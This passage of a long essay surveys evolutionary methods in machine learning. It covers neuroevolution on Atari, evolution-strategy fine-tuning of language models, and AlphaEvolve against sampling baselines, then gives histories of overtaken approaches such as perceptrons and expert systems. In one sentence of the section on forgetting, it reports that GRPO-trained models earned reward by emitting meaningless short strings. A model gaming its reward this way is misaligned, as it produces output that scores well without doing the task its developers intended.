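The two evolutionary methods needed 720 processor cores to reach their shorter times. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on a powerful desktop computer.

The genetic algorithm beat each of the other three methods on 6 of the 13 games. Compared with DQN, it had the advantage of five times as many frames to learn from, but it used only a fifth of the computation. A longer run of six billion frames used slightly more computation than DQN and thirty times as many frames. In that run, the genetic algorithm beat DQN on 7 games, A3C on 7 and the evolution strategy on 8. Needing more frames matters little in a simulator, which can produce them easily, but it matters a great deal for a physical robot.

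Two other details weaken the result. The A3C scores came from games that began at positions taken from human play, while the other methods' games began with a random delay. The team also compared its basic genetic algorithm with the original DQN, although improved versions such as Rainbow already existed. They defended this as a comparison of two basic methods, which is reasonable for comparing ideas, but a forecaster learns less from it about the best methods at the time.

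The most revealing comparison was with random search, which generates networks with random weights, never improves them, and reports the best one it finds. Given about the same number of frames as the genetic algorithm, random search beat DQN on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. It beat the evolution strategy on Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing, and A3C on Enduro, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture. In Frostbite, a player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. In less than an hour, random search found a network that built the igloo, entered it and went on to the next level. The network scored 3,620 in that playthrough and a median of 3,170 over 200 more, while DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

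The genetic algorithm had the best score on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, the same three games on which random search had beaten DQN. Its wins may therefore be due in large part to the gradient methods' poor scores on those games. It was doing more than guessing, since it outscored random search on all 13 games, by a statistically significant margin on 9. But the scores suggest that some of these games were easier than researchers had supposed, and that beating a famous method on them was a weak test. Juels and Wattenberg had used hill climbers to show the same weakness in the tests of the 1990s.

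The genetic algorithm did much worse than the evolution strategy at training a network of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. The evolution strategy passed the usual threshold for success after about 100 generations. The genetic algorithm took about 1,500 to pass it, and its result was still slightly lower. Such and colleagues could not explain the gap, given that genetic algorithms had done well on walking robots before.

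They also built a maze in which moving straight towards the goal leads into a dead end. The evolution strategy, the ordinary genetic algorithm, DQN and a close relative of A3C all failed to solve it. A genetic algorithm that ignored the reward and selected networks that ended up in new places solved it. This technique, called novelty search, came from earlier research on much smaller evolved networks, and the experiment showed that it still worked with four million weights. The team acknowledged that gradient methods might also have succeeded with better ways of exploring.

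The theory applies most directly to tasks with known answers, where evolution still needed far more computation than gradient descent. Qiu and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Zhang, Clune and Stanley, who used an evolution strategy to train an image network of about three million weights. The strategy could approximate the performance of ordinary gradient descent, but it needed a population of at least 10,000 candidates. Each step therefore takes at least 10,000 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of about three for backpropagation.

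### Fine-tuning language models, 2025 and 2026

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they almost always use gradient descent to train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, they adjust the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Researchers returned to evolution strategies for fine-tuning.

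Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 14 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50, for example. For this test they used models with up to eight billion weights and the population of 30 mentioned earlier. Each perturbed model answers the training problems, always choosing its most likely next word, and receives a score.

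The first version of the paper, from 2025, compared the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above their average more likely. The three-billion-weight model Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10.0 percent of the test problems before fine-tuning, 32.5 percent after fine-tuning with the better reinforcement-learning method, and 60.5 percent after fine-tuning with the evolution strategy.

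The February 2026 version added stronger baselines, built with a widely used software library and including an improved form of GRPO. The comparison changed considerably. All figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best original baseline | Best baseline, February 2026 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
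| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy still comes first on every model. But its average lead has fallen from 14.4 percentage points to 7.0, and on the smallest model the lead has almost vanished, although the evolution strategy itself did not change. The added baselines ran on default settings designed for mathematics problems, so tuning them might narrow the gap further. Montana and Davis's result raised the same difficulty in 1989, because a new method's lead depends partly on how much work went into its rival.

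In other respects the comparison was careful. Every method evaluated the same total number of answers, and the evolution strategy used the same settings for all seven models, while the original baselines were tuned separately for each. Matching the methods by number of answers also understates the efficiency of the evolution strategy, which runs no backward passes and doesn't need the memory for them.

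The evolution strategy's lead disappeared on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics model with seven billion weights and compared it with three published models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The original model solved 53.0 percent of MATH500, a set of competition problems. The reinforcement-learning models solved between 78.0 and 80.6 percent, and three versions fine-tuned with the evolution strategy solved between 76.6 and 80.6 percent. Qiu and colleagues claimed only that their method was competitive. They also reported large gains on Sudoku, from 2.5 to 69.5 percent, and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 0.2 to 29.5 percent. They gave no reinforcement-learning results for those two tasks, so the gains show that evolution can fine-tune a model but not that it does so better than other methods.

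Evolution may be able to compete even with billions of weights because the effective dimension is small, as discussed earlier. Another possible reason is how the two methods explore. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word of an answer and then receives one score for the whole, which makes it hard to determine which of perhaps a thousand choices earned the score. An evolution strategy makes its random choice once, when it perturbs the weights, and the perturbed weights then determine the whole answer. In 2019 Vemula and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically. According to Qiu and colleagues, they found that the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights when exploring in the weights, and with the fourth power of the length of the task when exploring in the actions. Evolution therefore has an advantage when answers are long and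 scored only at the end, and a disadvantage when models are large, unless only a few directions in the weights matter. Nobody has yet measured these effects separately in a language model, and Qiu and colleagues present their own explanation of the difference as a hypothesis.

### Cheaper perturbations

Perturbing billions of weights thousands of times itself takes a lot of computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a random number for each. Every candidate then has its own version of the layer, which is inefficient on graphics processors because they work best when many inputs pass through the same weights.

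EGGROLL, which Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues introduced in late 2025, reduces the resources this takes. In the form that needs the least computation, it draws one random number for each input and one for each output, 8,192 in total, and changes each weight by the product of the numbers for its input and output. The candidates can then share the original layer. To add a candidate's perturbation, the program multiplies each input by its random number, sums the products, and adds to each output that sum times the output's random number.

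This restricted perturbation gives only a slightly worse estimate of the gradient. For a layer with *m* inputs and *k* outputs, the expected squared length of a single estimate is (*m* + 2)(*k* + 2)|*g*|². With an independent number for every weight, it is (*mk* + 2)|*g*|², by the formula in the previous section. At 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two differ by about 0.1%. Kaya and Hashemi's proof of September 2026 also covers this kind of perturbation. EGGROLL therefore greatly reduces the computation per trial but leaves the number of trials needed almost unchanged, so it keeps the basic disadvantage against an exact gradient.

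Sarkar and colleagues reported that EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO at improving a model's reasoning. They also used it to pretrain a small recurrent language model, which reads text a piece at a time and carries a summary forward, using only whole-number arithmetic. This is an exception, since evolution is usually applied only after gradient descent has done the pretraining. But rounding to whole numbers makes the error change in jumps, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle, so the experiment tested evolution under the conditions that favor it most. It is weak evidence about whether evolution could pretrain a large model of the usual kind.

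### The dispute over forgetting

A model that gets better at Countdown may get worse at something else. Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies make this more likely.

Qiu and colleagues found evidence that the evolution strategy causes less forgetting than GRPO. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model to give shorter answers and measured how far the probabilities it assigned to its answers had drifted from those of the original model. With settings that earned similar rewards (0.889 for the evolution strategy and 0.881 for GRPO), the drift was 0.27 for the evolution strategy and 1.38 for GRPO. When GRPO had little or no penalty for drift, the model sometimes earned reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This never happened with the evolution strategy, although it had no such penalty. The team treated low drift as a sign that the model had kept its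 earlier abilities. But they trained on two questions and measured drift on eight easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, so a model could show low drift and still have lost many of those abilities.

In January 2026 another group reported the opposite: models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lost abilities that they had before, and lost more than models fine-tuned with GRPO. In April 2026 researchers compared the changes that the two methods make to the weights. The settings that Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown show why the weights are a sensible place to look:

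- At each step, the program rescales the 30 scores so that their average is 0 and their typical size is 1.
- It then multiplies each candidate's random numbers by its score and averages the results. For a single weight, the average of 30 such products has a typical size of 1/√30, or about 0.18.
- It multiplies that average by 0.0005, so the weight moves by about 0.00009.
- Random moves partly cancel, and after 500 steps they add up to about √500, or 22, times a single move. The total is roughly 0.002.

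That is twice the size of the perturbations the program used to test candidates, and it applies to nearly every weight in the model, including those with no influence on Countdown. A plain gradient step does not move a weight that has no effect on the score. Random drift is harmless to the task in training if most directions are flat for that task, and the same condition would allow a population of 30 to work. But a direction that is flat for Countdown may matter for translation or remembering facts. The small effective dimension that could explain why evolution strategies succeed might therefore also explain the forgetting.

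This argument makes forgetting plausible but doesn't show how much occurs. In August 2026 critics objected that the January finding rests on one model and one task. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the conciseness experiment, which also used one model and one task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same month, defends evolution strategies as a distinct way of training models to reason, not merely a weaker version of GRPO that saves memory. Measuring the forgetting would require fine-tuning several models with both methods until they improved by the same amount, then testing them on a broad range of unrelated abilities.

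### Which parts of evolutionary search came back

The recent successes relied mostly on mutation and selection, and hardly at all on recombination, which Holland and his students considered central. Evolution strategies combine candidates by taking a weighted average of many perturbations, but these all start from the same parent. The building-block hypothesis requires swapping working parts between different parents, which evolution strategies don't do.

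Crossover can fail on neural networks because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. For example, a network can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on by using one hidden unit that fires when at least one input is on and another that fires when both are. Suppose one parent has these units in that order and the other has them reversed. A child that takes its first unit from the first parent and its second from the second parent has two copies of the "at least one" unit and no "both" unit, so it can't solve the task, although both parents could. Montana and Davis knew of this problem in 1989 and designed a crossover that first matched up units with similar roles, but it worked no better than simpler kinds.

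That does not prove that recombination can't help train neural networks. Such and colleagues left it out of their experiment, so their results can't show that it would have failed, and they listed it among the techniques that might improve their algorithm. Still, there is little evidence in its favour. In 2024 Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to fine-tune about 9.5 million weights of a language model, and Qiu and colleagues report that it did worse than a standard gradient method.

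The fine-tuning results also depend on earlier gradient descent, because the models that Qiu and colleagues improved had already learned language, arithmetic and the form of an explanation in pretraining. With the same algorithm and settings, the final score on Countdown ranged from 14.4 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 66.8 percent for the largest, so most of the difference came from the starting model. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that evolution was about to replace backpropagation, since it relied on abilities the models had learned through backpropagation.

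The opposite mistake, underestimating evolution, was more common. Before 2017 many researchers assumed that evolution could not train networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, and the largest evolved robot controller that Such and colleagues knew of had 1,560. They reached four million with a simple five-step algorithm, mostly by adding computing power. Evolution strategies, at least, had been dormant rather than obsolete. The old doubts about their efficiency were correct for tasks with known answers and a smooth error function, but researchers had extended those doubts to reinforcement learning, where few had tried the method at that scale.

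## Evolutionary search inside systems built on language models

Evolution strategies can fine-tune a language model by changing its weights. Since about 2022, researchers have also combined evolutionary search with trained models whose weights stay fixed. The model rewrites programs, and the search selects which programs it rewrites next. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025. It beat a mathematical record that had stood since 1969, but later experiments raise doubts about how much of its success is due to evolution.

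### Genetic programming and its random changes

John Koza of Stanford University developed the older method, genetic programming, around 1990. It applies Holland's cycle of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation to programs instead of bit strings. Crossover swaps randomly chosen parts of two programs, and mutation replaces part of a program with random code.

Suppose the goal is a program that computes *x*² + *x*, and the population contains *x* × *x* + 1. This program has five parts, two operators and three values. If an operator can be +, − or ×, and a value can be *x*, 1 or 2, each part has two alternatives, so there are ten possible single mutations. Only one of them, changing the 1 to *x*, gives the right program. A computer can easily try all ten. But in a program with 200 parts and 20 alternatives for each, there are about ten billion ways to change three parts at once. If an improvement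 requires one particular combination of three changes, selection can help find it only if the intermediate steps also raise the score.

Several researchers consider uninformed variation the main weakness of genetic programming. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on artificial life and language models, argues that random mutation and uninformed crossover limited what the method could be used for. Programmers can write cleverer kinds of mutation by hand, but the *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) points out that these are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem.

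In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed using a language model to make the changes in an evolutionary search. Code training data also includes many records of people's edits, so a model trained on it can propose changes that a programmer would be likely to make. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's original training.

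Google DeepMind's FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, 2024) used a small language model to evolve single Python functions and found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. It needed millions of samples from the model to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can evolve hundreds of lines.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

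1. Pick a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
3. Have a language model propose an edit, in the form of passages to find and text to replace them with.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluator on the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad candidates don't reach the expensive ones.
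6. Store the program and its scores in the database.

The language model replaces the random mutation and crossover of genetic programming, but the population, scoring and selection remain. Because the prompt contains several programs, the model can combine ideas from them, as crossover did.

Novikov and colleagues selected programs for variety as well as score. They combined two older techniques: island models, which keep several separate populations, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type. A type might be a range of program lengths or a level of code complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Both techniques help prevent the loss of variety that hitchhiking caused in the Royal Road experiments with a genetic algorithm.

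For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), this is because calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with scoring a candidate solution. A single call can produce a program that tries millions of candidates in a 100-second search. Each new program starts from the best solution found so far and is scored by how much it improves on that solution.

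The evolved search program can itself use gradient descent. For the matrix problem described below, the starting program was a standard gradient-based optimiser. After fifteen mutations it was still gradient-based, but the mutations had added noise and new terms in its error measure, and changed its schedule.

### What the developers reported

Novikov and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so all the results in this table are the developer's own claims. Outsiders can check the mathematical constructions, which the team published, but not the figures for Google's own systems.

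| Task | Reported result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, previously 49 | Yes |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | At least 593, previously 592 | Yes |
| Total radius of circles packed in a square | 2.6358, previously 2.6340 | Yes |
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | No |
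| A routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster, which cuts training time by 1% | No |

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. Methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve, but unlike Strassen's, they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method uses fewer than 49 and can be applied repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues reported improvements for 14 matrix sizes in all.

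Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The data-centre rule gives each machine a priority of −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each, the priority is −3. On a machine with the same free processor capacity but four times the free memory, *m* is 1/8 and the priority is about −4.9. The rule therefore ranks the first machine higher, because the job is less likely to leave memory free there without processors to use it. Google chose this rule over one based on deep reinforcement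 learning, partly because engineers could read and debug it. Hillis, by contrast, could not explain his evolved sorting program.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post about the system's uses, listed further gains, including a 20 percent cut in the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. It also gave figures for commercial customers, and reported that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its models. These figures come from the seller and its customers, and the post does not compare the system with another method given the same effort.

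### Results from mathematicians

Georgiev and three colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The study is only partly independent, because another of the colleagues, Adam Zsolt Wagner, helped develop the system. AlphaEvolve found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several. In one case it wrote a program for a general construction, a second AI system proved the construction was correct, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

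They also reported the failures. AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements raised the score smoothly, and sometimes struggled otherwise. They thought experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the individual improvements, and that the system's main advantage was the number of problems it could handle. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts on some projects spent many months refining their problem statements and scoring rules.

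Outsiders have had some success with similar software. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. For a grid of 11 by 21, they found an arrangement with 116 ones, which matches the known upper limit and is therefore the maximum. They also found the maximum for two other sizes and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at a cost of 15 to 30 dollars each. However, they knew of no earlier published lower bounds for these sizes, and the system reproduced the maximum in only four of seven cases where it was already known. They did not test whether the same models would have done as well without evolution.

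### Evolution against repeated sampling

The obvious way to test whether evolution helps is to ask the same language model for many programs on the same budget, without evolving them, and keep the best one. This provides a baseline, as Juels and Wattenberg's hill climbers did for genetic algorithms.

Novikov and colleagues ran one such test. They compared full AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier results. Full AlphaEvolve did clearly better on both the matrix problem and the 11-dimensional sphere problem, averaged over three runs. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that selecting the better ones matters, because the comparison version did neither.

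*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) separated the two. The study used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 of model use per problem. Since AlphaEvolve is not open source, the study compared a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods. Repeated sampling asks the model for each program independently. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

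| Method | Builds on earlier programs | Favours high scorers | At least as good as ShinkaEvolve | At least as good as AlphaEvolve's reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | No | No | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Sequential sampling | Yes | No | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Yes | Yes | – | 3 of 9 |

Selection by score therefore added little or nothing at this budget. It also added little or nothing when all three methods wrote 50 programs each for ten difficult optimisation problems, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system on six, but repeated sampling did so on only two. The model seems to need its earlier attempts as input on that kind of task.

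How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem by hand, and all three of their methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its published result on circle packing in all three runs with them but in only one of three without them.

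This study has weaknesses too. It ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and other evolutionary systems may be better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. In the first version of the study, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems, but in the later version it did so on only four. On the sphere problem, the best of the three methods placed 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve placed 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which may explain the gap, but the 20-dollar experiments cannot rule out that the gap was due to evolution.

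There is little evidence from larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues cite a May 2026 study of mathematical proofs, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, as finding that a very simple system could compete with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. In that study's basic system, several copies of a language model each revise their own proof using error messages from a proof checker, and they share nothing. But proving theorems is a different task from searching for good constructions, and error messages give the model much more information than a score does.

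### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the search process using records of 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs covered four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The most common type of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines that the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that some of the effort went into undoing and redoing the same changes, although restoring a deleted line can be the right decision. The final program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming.

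Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard statistical method limited to 24 trials. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program evolution had produced by the end of the run. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned version of an earlier program reached 0.886. Evolution may still have found the useful structure early on, but ordinary tuning could have produced much of the later improvement.

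### Vindication, absorption or a borrowed name

These systems arguably vindicate genetic programming. Hillis hoped that selection could produce better programs than people write by hand, and the 48-multiplication method is an example. Researchers had identified random mutation as the weak point of genetic programming, and Lehman and colleagues predicted in 2022 that language models would fix it. On this view, genetic programming was dormant because it lacked one technique. Experiments by Georgiev and colleagues offer some support. Runs that mixed in a cheaper, weaker model sometimes beat runs that used only the best models, and Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model added variety, which an evolutionary process needs.

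AlphaEvolve retains more of evolutionary search than the name. It keeps a population of programs and selects from it, and its developers found that it did worse when it could not build on earlier programs. The argument that only the name has survived does have some support. Sequential sampling, which does not select by score until the final choice, did as well as a full evolutionary system on small budgets. A line of descent six edits long is also very short compared with the 50 to 500 generations of a typical genetic algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues introduce AlphaEvolve by comparing it with hill climbing, which is how Haigh described genetic algorithms.

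Absorption best fits the evidence. Evolutionary search survives as an outer loop around a language model trained by gradient descent, and the model supplies what genetic programming lacked. Novikov and colleagues found that better models gave better results. Vindication would require evidence that selection clearly beats sequential sampling when both use the same model, the same problem setup and a budget much larger than 20 dollars.

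## Case histories of approaches that were overtaken

Genetic programming stalled, and decades later it became useful inside systems built on another approach. To judge how common this is, a forecaster can compare it with four other approaches that lost their lead: perceptrons, expert systems, hidden Markov models for speech recognition, and support vector machines for image recognition. They lost it for different reasons, and only the last two were clearly beaten by a rival approach on a shared test.

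### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt's group at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory built the Mark I perceptron in the late 1950s. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units that each responded to a random selection of sensors, and eight response units that gave the answer. Only the connections to the response units were adjustable. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, Olazaran (1991) reports that each adjustable weight needed its own electric motor, so the machine's 512 weights filled a room.

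The perceptron learned from corrections. If a response unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the trainer raised the weights of the active connections. If it fired wrongly, the trainer lowered them. For example, a unit might have to learn to fire when at least one of two inputs is on. It fires when the weights of its active inputs plus a constant add up to more than zero. The trainer adjusts the constant like the weight of an input that is always on. The two weights and the constant start at zero, and each correction changes the constant and any active weights by 1.

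| Input | Total | Fires? | Correction | Weights and constant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on | 0 | No (wrong) | Raise | 1, 0, 1 |
| Second on | 1 | Yes | – | 1, 0, 1 |
| Both on | 2 | Yes | – | 1, 0, 1 |
| Both off | 1 | Yes (wrong) | Lower | 1, 0, 0 |
| First on | 1 | Yes | – | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second on | 0 | No (wrong) | Raise | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both on | 3 | Yes | – | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both off | 1 | Yes (wrong) | Lower | 1, 1, 0 |

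After two passes the unit answers correctly for every input. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that this procedure always finishes if suitable weights exist. If the unit must fire only when exactly one input is on, no such weights exist, and the corrections never end.

Expectations were far higher than this. In 1958 the New York Times, as quoted by The Open University, reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt was franker about its limits in his technical writing. He acknowledged that it classified shapes by how much they overlapped on the sensors, so a perceptron that had learned to recognise a square on the left would not recognise the same square on the right. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to separate a figure from its background.

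A second layer of adjustable weights would have removed the limit that Minsky and Papert later proved, but nobody knew how to train one. Part of the difficulty was that each unit's output jumped from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect on it and gradient descent had no slope to follow. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried repeatedly to train a second layer and gave up in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up at about the same time, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language Lisp, and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with a symbolic model of its surroundings.

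Money was short as well. The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but it never supported Rosenblatt. Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969, when two of the three main American groups had already left the field. Its theorems covered single-layer machines. Minsky and Papert had only an intuitive judgement that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but few people were left to explore it, and Rosenblatt died in 1971.

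Symbolic AI had therefore replaced perceptrons within about eleven years of the newspaper report. The two camps seem never to have competed on a common test, so there are no scores to compare. The least-mean-squares rule, a relative of Rosenblatt's learning rule, had more success outside AI. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised it in 1960, and it corrects each weight in proportion to the error. Engineers used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to let modems adapt to each line, and by the time Olazaran interviewed Widrow, even the cheapest modems contained it. Backpropagation, which brought neural networks back in 1986, is a generalisation of the same rule. Neural networks returned a second time with AlexNet in 2012, 43 years after the book.

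### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them with a separate program called an inference engine. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the systems that made the approach famous, including R1, which worked out the parts needed for the Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers, and PROSPECTOR, which looked for deposits of valuable metals. MYCIN diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. In a blind test published in 1979, eight specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis. They judged MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of the medical faculty.

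Industry and governments expected a great deal from such results. Senator puts investment in 1985 alone at around a billion dollars. Japan had launched a ten-year, $850 million computing project in 1981 that emphasised AI, and the United States and Britain soon responded with their own programmes. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) quotes Russell and Norvig's claim that nearly every major American corporation had an AI group and was using or investigating expert systems.

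The systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so people had to update the rules whenever the world changed. This gets harder as a system grows, because a new rule can interact with any of the old ones. Going from one thousand rules to two thousand raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about two million. Companies that sold inference engines without the knowledge to run them found that customers wanted the knowledge, which was the expensive part. Even a good system often helped less than people would expect from its score. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, as Senator points out, and hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use.

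The boom lasted about a decade. Companies moved to ordinary software built around databases, while researchers turned to methods that learned from data. No single rival took over the tasks, and no test decided the outcome. Many of the rules survived under other names. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM reports that the industry rebranded the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s and that rule-based automation became central to network security. Database systems such as Oracle's also gained rule processing.

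MYCIN matched specialists on a fair test, and a forecaster in 1979 could easily have taken that as a sign that medical expert systems were about to spread. The test did not measure the cost of upkeep or how the system behaved outside its speciality, and both turned out to matter more than the test result.

### Hidden Markov models in speech recognition

A hidden Markov model treats a recording as evidence about a sequence of hidden states, such as words or parts of words. It contains the probability that each state follows the previous one and the probability that each state produces a particular sound. The recogniser multiplies these probabilities and chooses the sequence with the highest product. For example, a recording might fit "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but "ice cream" might be three times as common in English text, at 0.003 against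 0.001. The products are 0.0005 and 0.0012, so the program writes "ice cream" without using any information about what the words mean.

Most researchers in the 1970s thought that a machine would need built-in knowledge of language to recognize speech. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM trained its models on text instead. Machine-readable text was scarce before the web, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs of this kind took dictation on home computers, and Haigh notes that Apple's Siri still used the same basic approach in 2011.

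By then the weak part of the model was the part that scored how well a sound fitted a state. Recognisers described each state's typical sounds with a mixture of bell curves, which captured the variety of real speech rather poorly. Researchers replaced that part with a neural network of several layers and kept the rest of the model. In 2011 a Microsoft team trained both versions on the same 309 hours of telephone conversations. The older version got 27.4 percent of words wrong, and the version with the neural network got 18.5 percent wrong. The older version was still improving with more data, but it needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6 percent on the same test.

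The hidden Markov model had led speech recognition for roughly 30 years. Neural networks replaced the bell curves in it within about three years. Later systems often dropped the rest of the model as well and trained one network to turn sound directly into text. One popular way of training such a network still uses a procedure developed for hidden Markov models, which sums the probabilities of all the ways to align a recording with its transcript.

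### Support vector machines in image recognition

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the boundary is *w* · *x* + *b* = 0, scaled so that the nearest examples on either side give +1 and −1, the width of the gap is 2/|*w*|. Training therefore finds the smallest |*w*| that puts every example on the right side, with some allowance for exceptions. This problem has a single best solution, and a standard program will find it. Training a neural network came with no such guarantee, and researchers in the 1990s worried about local minima.

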